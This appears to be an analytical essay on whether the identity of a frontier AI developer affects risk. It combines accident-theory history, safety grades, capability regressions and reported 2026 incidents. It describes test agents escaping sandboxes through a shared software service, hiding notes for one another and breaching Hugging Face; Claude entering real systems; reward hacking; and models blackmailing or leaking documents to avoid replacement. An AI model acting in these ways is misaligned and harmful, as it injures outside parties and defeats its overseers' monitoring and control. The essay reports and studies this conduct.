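Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic looks good to people who believe the problems are hard but its methods can solve them, and that things look grim for everyone if the problems are harder than that. This is roughly the difference between the weak and strong forms of the method view. Another difficulty is that OpenAI's founders reasoned in much the same way about Google. Every company entering the race can believe it is the one with the 15% risk, but they can't all be right.

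### Similar machines, different accident records

Sociologists have argued for forty years about whether good management can make a dangerous technology safe. Charles Perrow thought that for some technologies it couldn't. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Maintenance staff had left valves closed on the backup supply, and a relief valve opened and then stuck open. The control room light for that valve went out when the system sent the signal to close it, even though the valve was still open. The operators concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

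Perrow argued that two properties make such accidents inevitable, though rare. One is interactive complexity, where parts affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators can't see. The other is tight coupling, where a fault spreads before anyone has time to understand it. Adding safety devices can make matters worse, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. Complexity also requires operators to use their own judgement, while tight coupling requires strict central control, and Perrow doubted that an organisation could have both. He wanted to abandon nuclear power. His theory is a kind of method view, in which the danger comes from the system, whoever runs it.

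A group at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, replied by studying organisations that had far fewer accidents than expected. On American aircraft carriers, they found a strict hierarchy in quiet periods, but during flight operations authority moved to whoever knew most about the problem. Even a junior sailor could stop a landing. On the carrier *Carl Vinson*, a sailor once reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine might have sucked it in. The officers diverted the aircraft in the air to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and commended the sailor at a ceremony the next day.

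The Berkeley group showed that Perrow's two demands can be combined, at least by people who practise the same operation thousands of times. AI developers don't have that advantage, since they get a new and more capable model every few months. A clean record can also be partly luck. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan looked for near misses in the handling of American nuclear weapons and found enough to side mostly with Perrow. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm. Faulty alarm wiring at a base in Wisconsin sent pilots running to interceptors carrying nuclear weapons, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

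Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) explains how careful people can slide into danger. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets on several flights. Engineers investigated each time and decided that the risk was acceptable, partly because the shuttle had come back. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. On the night before the launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather, since cold stiffens the seals. NASA's managers challenged them, the company's own managers overruled them, and seven people died. Vaughan found that the managers had followed the rules of an organisation that had gradually got used to a warning sign, and that none of them had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

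Some operators are still more dangerous than others. In March 2011 a tsunami about 13 metres high hit two Japanese nuclear plants with reactors of the same general type. The company that built Onagawa, the plant nearer to the earthquake, had put it almost 15 metres above the sea, and its reactors shut down safely. Another company had dug away a cliff to build Fukushima Daiichi at 10 metres. The water flooded its backup generators, and three cores melted. Management made the difference because people already knew about tsunamis and could build higher. Good management would help less against a danger nobody knew how to recognise.

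### What the safety ratings measure

AI companies differ a lot in their declared safety practices. The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development, publishes grades for them about twice a year. For its July 2026 *AI Safety Index*, seven experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to governance. They used evidence up to 3 June from public documents, test results and a survey of the companies. Each reviewer chose how to weigh the evidence, and the institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F 0.

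The leading companies' scores had barely changed since the Future of Life Institute published its *AI Safety Index* (2025) in December. The newer scores below come from eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
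| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |

The two-grade gap between Anthropic and xAI is good evidence that some companies make more effort than others. The reviewers found no sign of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions. The gap is much weaker evidence about the danger itself. No company got more than a C− in existential safety, the area closest to this dispute, and the reviewers called the leaders' efforts "entirely inadequate".

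A company that publishes its policies and fills in the survey will also get better grades than an equally safe company that does neither. As eWeek points out, the grades don't certify how safely a model performs in use. The reviewers stopped collecting evidence in early June, so the events of the following months are a rough test of the grades.

### Promises to pause

The top companies' grades had held up even though their promises had become weaker. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to specified dangers. The panel called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group ARI, reaches a similar verdict about the three leading developers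 and adds that no external standard prevented this.

Anthropic's case matters most here, because its strategy depends on setting an example. In the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company dropped its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risk. Calvin also complained that Anthropic's second, weaker framework, which supplements the policy, has no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. Amodei defends both changes as necessary for flexibility.

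Flexibility is useful when nobody knows what next year's models will be like, and a badly written promise can force a company to do something pointless. But some of the new pledges depend on what competitors do, which weakens the careful-developer argument. In the race model, one team cut the total risk from 50% to about 12% because it took full precautions whatever its rival did. That result doesn't apply to a company that will stop only if the others do. The reviewers also thought the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", which suggests that companies copy a leader's retreats as well as its safeguards.

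### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. The company reduced the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability, and ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the sandboxes had no internet access, but they could all reach Artifactory, an internet-connected service from which agents installed software.

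Agents that were stuck on a task discovered that they could leave notes for one another in Artifactory. They also made it relay their requests to the internet. Some of them then looked for answers on Hugging Face, where developers share models and data. Between 10 and 12 July they collected login credentials that users had left exposed, exploited previously unknown flaws, and gained high-level access to several clusters of Hugging Face's servers. Most of these agents already had the right answer. They had read online that the test also checked how an agent found the answer, but OpenAI's version didn't, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

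Much of this resembles the accidents Perrow described. A tool for installing software had connected machines that OpenAI believed were separate. After the agents' activity crashed Artifactory on 4 July, a security team removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the service, wiping the agents' message board in the process. The people running the response didn't know the board existed. They let the tests resume, and by 8 July the agents had made a new one.

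OpenAI had also missed chances that a more careful company might have taken. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using the message board and forbidden internet access, but the warning didn't reach the people who later dealt with the crash. OpenAI had software that monitors models' written reasoning but didn't run it on these tests. It later calculated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The company also found that giving the model the normal ChatGPT instructions and controls could make it over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test.

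The tendency to cheat came from training, though, which gives the method view some support. During a training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents probed the limits of their environment more and more often, and the training process rewarded some of them for it. Any company that rewards models for passing automatic checks can get the same result. In its technical report, OpenAI (2026) describes such cheating, known as reward hacking, as a common problem. Researchers had joked for a decade about a program that learned to drive a boat in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race, and reward hacking had become about as familiar to them as damaged seals were to NASA's engineers.

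Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its systems, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI didn't connect the attack with its agents until 20 July. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as arguing that no "single company working in secret" would solve AI safety. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in that view because its business is sharing models, but its staff did notice the intruders before OpenAI did.

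An organisation can catch problems like this early only if its staff feel able to report them. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three deny this. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that he replied that talking to METR was his job.

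Outsiders can't tell who is right, and a company that never enforced its rules on secrets would be dangerous too. But the three researchers also warned that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. If so, the messages had the opposite effect of the ceremony for the sailor who lost a tool, and they did damage even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals.

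### Claude on real computer systems

Anthropic got a better grade but had similar incidents. After OpenAI's disclosure, it searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three in which Claude had got into real companies' systems. The search missed a fourth, from January, which staff found while assembling records for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search, through about 481 million records, which found nothing else as bad. In all four cases, an outside partner had built the test and told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had connected it to the internet by mistake.

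Anthropic wrote to Congress that incidents of this kind were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", though it later walked the letter back. That explanation fails for another case, which the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August, because the institute had deliberately left internet access on. It had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the model went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%). The safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models were off, as they were in the other four cases.

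By the end of August, Anthropic had changed its explanation. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed a failure of operational security and two faults in the model: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It added that it had described both faults in earlier publications about its models. That disclosure is honest, and Vaughan would also have expected it, because a company can get used to a fault by documenting it.

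More cases followed in October. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. It had usually worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam and were angry that Anthropic had taken two months to find and report it. Anthropic thought the effects were minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal tests.

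### Why METR thought the risk was low

Despite all this, Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, maintains that as of July, misalignment in the company's models was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It argues that the models probably can't do much in secret, that the faults Anthropic knows about would do little harm, and that severe unknown faults are unlikely. If the models do have such faults, it argues, the company's monitoring would probably limit the damage. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a guide to the report, identifies the first of these claims as the key one.

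The report is frank about Anthropic's mistakes, and Mowshowitz goes through several of them in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had let its training process grade the models' written reasoning quite a lot, which can teach a model to hide what it is doing. It had directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour during a real training run. It had also left some agents with access to sensitive resources unmonitored and unrestricted. These are ordinary mistakes by a company that tries harder than most to avoid them, and none of them follows from the mathematics of neural networks.

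METR reviewed the argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but they thought this was mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

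The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It asked for only minor changes, and the reviewers didn't alter their conclusions. A company that lets outsiders publish such a verdict behaves better than one that doesn't invite them in. But if the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, a careless company with equally capable models would have most of the same protection, and both companies would lose it as their models improved. So far nobody has shown that Anthropic's care halves the chance of a catastrophe, as the 15% and 30% in the example assume.

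### A dangerous method or careless companies?

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the best safety grades, had the best-documented incidents of 2026. This may be partly because they look harder for incidents, so it doesn't clearly support the method view. Suppose a careful company has 10 incidents a year and reports 8 of them, while a careless one has 30 and reports 3. The careful company would appear almost three times as dangerous, even though it had a third as many incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI also have some of the most capable models, and a weaker model couldn't have got into Hugging Face however carelessly its owner ran it.

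The causes of the incidents are more informative than their number. Models at both companies pushed past limits to finish a task, which suggests that something in their shared training method produces this tendency. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) likewise discussed the Hugging Face incident together with patterns across the industry. But precautions the companies already had, such as monitoring software and the normal restrictions on public models, would probably have prevented or shortened several of the incidents. The danger seems to have come from the training method, and the companies then failed to contain it.

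The weak form of the method view predicts this, and under that form, who builds AI can still matter a great deal. The strong form is about systems far more capable than these, so the incidents can't confirm it. They do count against the hopeful assumption that a company with a good reputation for safety will already be doing the obvious things.

Careless organisations can improve. From 1915 to 1963 the United States Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat. After the *Thresher* sank in April 1963 with 129 people on board, the Navy began the SUBSAFE programme, which requires documented proof that the parts keeping the sea out meet its standard. The Navy has lost one submarine since then, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which was never SUBSAFE-certified. Submarine designs also improved over this period, but the water pressure at any given depth stayed the same.

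OpenAI has begun to make changes of this sort. It now requires monitoring for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Staff have 30 minutes to show that a severe alert is false, and are expected to pause the work if they can't. If serious incidents become rare at companies that take such precautions and stay common elsewhere, there will be much better evidence than there is now that it matters who builds AI. Carelessness will no longer explain the incidents if they continue at the same rate with every monitor running.

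To find out, someone would need to measure incidents the same way at each company, with models of similar ability. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a first attempt at a common assessment and covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. xAI and DeepSeek, which have failing grades, did not take part.

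## Do capabilities come from scale or from particular firms?

A careful company controls only its own models, so the value of its care depends partly on how soon less careful companies can build equally capable ones. That depends on whether capability comes mostly from training compute, which any rich company can buy, or from techniques that one firm keeps secret.

### The regression study

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much each of these contributes. They collected 809 language models that appeared between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from law to physics. They worked out training compute from parameters and tokens by the usual rule of thumb, and then fitted this equation:

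ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.789 · log10(C) + period + developer + remainder

Here y is the model's score, corrected for lucky guesses, and C is its training compute. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, which is 0 at 50% and can keep rising as the score approaches 100%. The period term is the same for every model from the same period, so it captures progress shared across the field. The developer term is the same for all of one company's models, so it captures any advantage specific to that company. The remainder is whatever is specific to one model.

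A model that scores 50% has log-odds of 0. Ten times the compute raises log10(C) by 1 and the log-odds by 0.79, which corresponds to a score of 69%. Another tenfold increase in compute raises the score to 83%.

Dividing any other term by 0.789 and raising 10 to the result gives the multiple of compute that would have had the same effect. The period term is 0.692 higher for the latest models than for the earliest, so shared progress had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5. Microsoft's developer term is 1.407, so its advantage over the small developers who serve as the baseline is equivalent to having about 61 times as much compute.

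Across all 809 models, compute accounts for 32% of the variation in scores and the developer for 14%. Nearly half comes from differences between individual models that the equation can't explain. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used their compute 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th, so any proprietary methods a firm has don't benefit all its models equally.

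Compute matters much more at the frontier. The best model in the earliest period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%. The best in the latest, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6% and used almost 5,000 times the compute. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama 2's performance to compute and 88% of GPT-4.5's. Between the two models, compute alone would have raised the log-odds by 2.9, shared progress by 0.7, and the switch from Meta to OpenAI by 0.3. The actual rise was only about 2.5 because GPT-4.5 did worse than is usual for an OpenAI model of its size. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no firm or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute than its rivals.

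They found more secret sauce in small models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell about 50-fold, to the 10^21.4 FLOP of Nvidia's Minitron 4B. That is only enough to train a 4-billion-parameter model on about 100 billion tokens. Nvidia needed so little because it cut down a larger model it had already trained, then trained the smaller model to imitate the original. The 10^21.4 FLOP doesn't include the compute used to train the larger model, so some of what looks like secret sauce is compute that Nvidia had used earlier.

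### How well the numbers hold up

The estimates are least precise for the companies that matter most here. The table converts some of the developer terms into compute factors relative to small developers. The 95% ranges are rough, and they understate the uncertainty because they treat the 0.789 as exact.

| Developer | How many times as far its compute goes | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 61 | 37 to 99 |
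| xAI | 13 | 0.2 to 950 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 0.2 to 550 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 0.2 to 380 |
| Google | 6 | 2 to 19 |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 0.6 to 8 |

OpenAI might be a fifth as efficient as a small developer or several hundred times as efficient. The regression shows that some firms get more from their compute than others, but it can't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic is one of them.

Compute's share at the frontier is also less certain than "80 to 90%" suggests. OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-4.5's training compute, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate, which they describe as very uncertain. If the true figure were a tenth of that estimate, compute would account for about 2.1 of the 2.5 rise in log-odds. The coefficient of 0.789 comes from all 809 models, most of which are versions of 211 base models. When Mertens and colleagues looked only at the larger half of the major developers' models,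 a tenfold increase in compute added 0.467 to the log-odds, which would raise a score from 50% to only 61%. With that coefficient, compute accounts for about 1.7 of the 2.5, and with both changes it accounts for half.

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the outside estimates. The best late model is then DeepSeek V3, which scored 73.2% and used about 80 times as much compute as Llama 2. Compute accounts for 1.5 of the total rise of 1.8. (Their appendix gives the total rise as 2.5, which looks like a slip because it doesn't match the two scores.) So compute still contributes far more than everything else, though perhaps not by as much as the headline result suggests.

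A more basic difficulty is that the effects of methods and scale are hard to separate. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. The equation gives each period and each developer one multiplier for models of every size, so it would attribute much of that technique's benefit to compute. Mertens and colleagues checked whether compute had become more effective over time. Their estimates suggested that it had, but were too imprecise to be conclusive.

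The study also rests mainly on one exam. In a second analysis, which used a set of hard mathematics problems, compute accounted for 73% of the latest frontier model's performance, and the spread in efficiency within companies grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no figures for the compute those models use while answering. When they put the models back in, scale was still the largest influence on frontier progress, but a smaller one. The data stop in March 2025, and developers have since put far more effort into reasoning, so the study probably understates what a firm's own methods contribute now.

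### How fast rivals catch up

If only compute mattered, many of the companies behind the leaders would have little hope of catching up. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The regression's coefficient implies that when a leader scores 80%, an equally skilled follower with a tenth of the compute should score about 64%.

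A poorer company could compensate by inventing better methods, and DeepSeek has invented several. But Epoch AI doubts that poorer companies invent faster in general. Companies use most of their compute for experiments, so richer companies can try more ideas, and they can also pay researchers more. Many of the biggest advances, including reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google.

Imitating a capability is easier than developing it first. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024 and announced that reinforcement learning on long written reasoning had worked, but it didn't publish the details of its method. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, 130 days later, and several other developers followed within months. Epoch AI estimates that R1's training took 4 × 10^24 FLOP and guesses that o1's took ten times as much. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold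 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Knowing that something can be done helps a great deal, because a company can then put people on the problem without worrying that it has no solution.

Epoch AI still doubts that a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up the difference by copying them. Even a company that understood a rival's new model on the day it came out would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leaders also copy the followers.

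Most of the leaders keep their best models closed, so open-weight models give a rough measure of how far behind the followers are. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open model's score on a broad index and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. When the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026, the model was 64 days behind. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because another 29 days had passed. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. A rich American company therefore trailed a Chinese one by about three months, which suggests that money alone does not determine who is ahead.

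Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI uses its own index of general capability. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers cyberattack skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Barry does the same in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI published in October. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

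| Source | What it measures | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, from January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Cyberattack skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cyberattack skills, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private tests | 8 to 10 months |

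The difference between public and private tests suggests that followers tune their models to well-known tests, or that the questions have leaked into their training data. For work that no public test covers, the lag may be closer to 8 to 10 months. Raschka points out that leaders may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released, which would make every lag in the table too short.

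Even so, these are short delays for skills that can do serious harm. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks by itself, and gave it only to selected defenders. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found similar skills in GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu. In their simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and never got past Claude's. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but the American government's AI testing centre also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks. In a further test listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for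 roughly $1,000 each.

Within half a year, another company had the skill but not the safeguards. That fits the claim that others will soon have whatever the leader has, but it also means that the builder affects how easily criminals can use the skill.

### Learning from a rival's model

Some of this catching up depends on the leaders. In distillation, a company trains its own model on answers from a stronger one. DeepSeek openly used outputs from its own R1 to train several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The version with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% on a set of mathematics problems, against R1's 97.3%, and 62.1% on graduate-level science questions, against R1's 71.5%. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9% in mathematics and 33.8% in science. Small models can evidently learn a narrow skill much better than broad knowledge.

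Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, less than a thousandth of the number used to pretrain a leading model.

The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and Epoch AI cites an estimate that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens that way. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that an American official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

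Epoch AI's evidence fits the second account better. It weakly suggests that distillation can reduce the compute a company needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. If the reduction is fourfold, the follower in the earlier example, with a tenth of the leader's compute, would score about 74% instead of 64%, against the leader's 80%. This is a big help but still leaves a gap, and reasoning models usually also need large-scale reinforcement learning of their own.

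Distillation makes a short lag harder to interpret. A company can't train on Claude's answers until Anthropic lets people use Claude. If Anthropic sold its best model only to a few trusted customers, a follower that relied on distillation would fall further behind. So a three-month lag doesn't prove that the follower would have matched the leader three months later on its own. This matters when someone proposes to restrain or remove a leader.

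### Two refutations in one month

A better test of whether a capability belongs to one firm is whether two firms reach the same result independently. Two firms did so in October 2026 with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption on which many results in computer science had relied. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that a list of conditions, each involving three variables, is satisfied. Trying every possibility can take 2^n attempts, and according to the hypothesis no method could avoid that kind of exponential growth.

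OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis by one of its models on 26 October, with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic posted its own refutation that month in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Anthropic says an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. If that date is right, Claude found it ten days before OpenAI released its refutation. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

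AI companies, like the physicists of 1939, seem to be close behind one another. Human experts had failed for decades to find the refutation, and then two companies' models found it at nearly the same time. Most likely, both models had recently become good enough by similar means.

But researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI read the same papers and move between the two companies, and both companies have enormous amounts of compute. The episode is good evidence that neither had a unique ability in this kind of mathematics, but we can infer much less from it about whether a company with a tenth of their compute could have done the same. It is also only one case, and people are more likely to notice a coincidence like this than a discovery that nobody else was close to making.

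### Do unpublished methods now count for more?

Most of this evidence favours scale, but OpenAI's progress in 2026 complicates it. If compute grows steadily, the scaling law predicts that loss will fall more slowly each year. OpenAI's progress instead accelerated, and Cotra and Denain's post for METR dates the start of the sevenfold speed-up to February 2026. OpenAI either began to increase its compute much faster, found better ways to use it, or both, and it hasn't published enough for outsiders to tell how much each contributed.

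gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of comments on LessWrong, offers an unexciting explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. It then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research all at once, in a model that Greg Brockman described in much the same terms. After that it could quickly use compute that it had been unable to use well before.

The numbers make this fairly plausible. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 in March 2023, and OpenAI had reached about 0.76 by roughly the autumn of 2026, an average fall of 0.043 a year. That is only twice the rate that METR measured for the slow years. The sevenfold figure comes from comparing a stall with the recovery from it. But gw's account doesn't support the claim that scale alone determines capabilities. OpenAI had more money than almost anyone, yet it spent two years unable to turn more compute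 into a much better pretrained model, which suggests that some firms are better at using chips than others.

Pretraining loss also doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. The two had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. These scores are probably on Epoch AI's index. If so, the 22-point gain is nearly three times the 8 points by which open-weight models trailed closed ones in early 2026.

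The capability indexes also don't show the sharp bend that appears in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's researchers hypothesised on 5 December that this gap may arise because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. For now, a sevenfold change in loss isn't good evidence of a sevenfold change in ability.

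A method can also give one company a lead for a while and then spread. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts that began in 2024, looks at the companies separately on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same about a year later, in late 2025. The second speed-up might just be the result of Anthropic adopting large-scale reinforcement learning late.

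METR, by contrast, tentatively credits most of Anthropic's speed-up to AI helping with the research. Its staff saw internal data, while nostalgebraist had only public scores, which are sparse and noisy. The public evidence for the earlier speed-up is also messy. Epoch AI notes that several changes came within a few months of one another, including more reinforcement learning and more compute for each answer. One of its four measures, a set of coding tasks that allowed few attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up.

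If nostalgebraist is right, the firm's identity mattered for about a year, until its rival had the method too. The advantage could last longer if METR is right, because a company with the best research assistant can use it to build the next one before any other company has the first.

The companies act as if they have secrets worth keeping. Anthropic told METR that it had redacted the assessment to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Pachocki wrote that publishing OpenAI's losses took some thought because it would show competitors where the company stood. Firms often exaggerate the value of their secrets, and some of what Anthropic removed may have been plans or spending figures rather than methods. But Anthropic redacted enough to lose some credibility.

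Unpublished methods therefore probably matter more than they did in the regression's data, although rivals don't yet seem to take longer to catch up. Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, and Raschka's figure for December was also three months. The same lag can still mean a larger advantage. If the frontier now moves twice as fast, as METR found at Anthropic, a rival four months behind is as far behind in capability as one eight months behind used to be.

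## Do models from different developers misbehave in the same ways?

If rivals reach a leader's abilities within months, it matters whether their models have the same faults. A fault should appear in every company's models if it comes from the shared training method, but not if it comes from one company's choices. To tell which is the case, researchers have put models from several developers into the same invented situations and counted how often each one does something harmful.

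Most of this work concerns agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent chooses on its own to act harmfully, against its instructions or its operator's interests. One of the studies also measures a separate failure, helping a criminal who asks for help.

### The blackmail tests of 2025

Anthropic published the best-known study, by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, in 2025. They tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. Each model played Alex, an agent that handled email at a fictional company and had instructions to serve American interests. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and would replace Alex that afternoon with a system that had different goals. The researchers wrote the emails so that honest ways of stopping the replacement looked hopeless.

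Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In another scenario, where nobody threatened to replace the model but the company's plans conflicted with its goal, all 16 models leaked secret documents to a supposed rival at least occasionally. When Lynch's group removed both the threat and the conflict, the only harmful act was one leak by Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in 100 runs.

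The researchers concluded that the misbehavior was "not a quirk of any particular company's approach", which supports the method view. The support is stronger because they had adjusted the scenarios to make two Claude models misbehave, and the same wording also made most of the other companies' models misbehave.

The rates still varied widely. GPT-4o blackmailed in 15% of runs, Claude Haiku 3.5 in 10% and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B in 9%. Llama 4 Maverick never did, though a small addition to the prompt raised its rate to 12%. Anthropic's models ranged from 10% to 96%, nearly the full range of all 16 models, so a model's developer did not predict its behavior well.

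Size was also a poor predictor of misbehavior. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* describes the same test on seven smaller models. Google's Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, blackmailed in 28% of runs, and Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion, in 3%. The operator's instructions also made a large difference. Three lines telling the model that all strategies were acceptable raised the rate for Mistral's Ministral 8B from 18% to 68%. *Agentic Misalignment in Sub-Frontier Models*, a summary of the results, attributes the differences between model families to how well their safety training worked.

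### The same tests a year later

In May 2026 the test grew to 22 models from nine developers. The latest OpenAI and Anthropic models in it were GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. All five blackmailed in 0 or 1% of runs under every condition they were tested under, even when told in their instructions that no human would review their actions. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, still blackmailed in 91% of runs.

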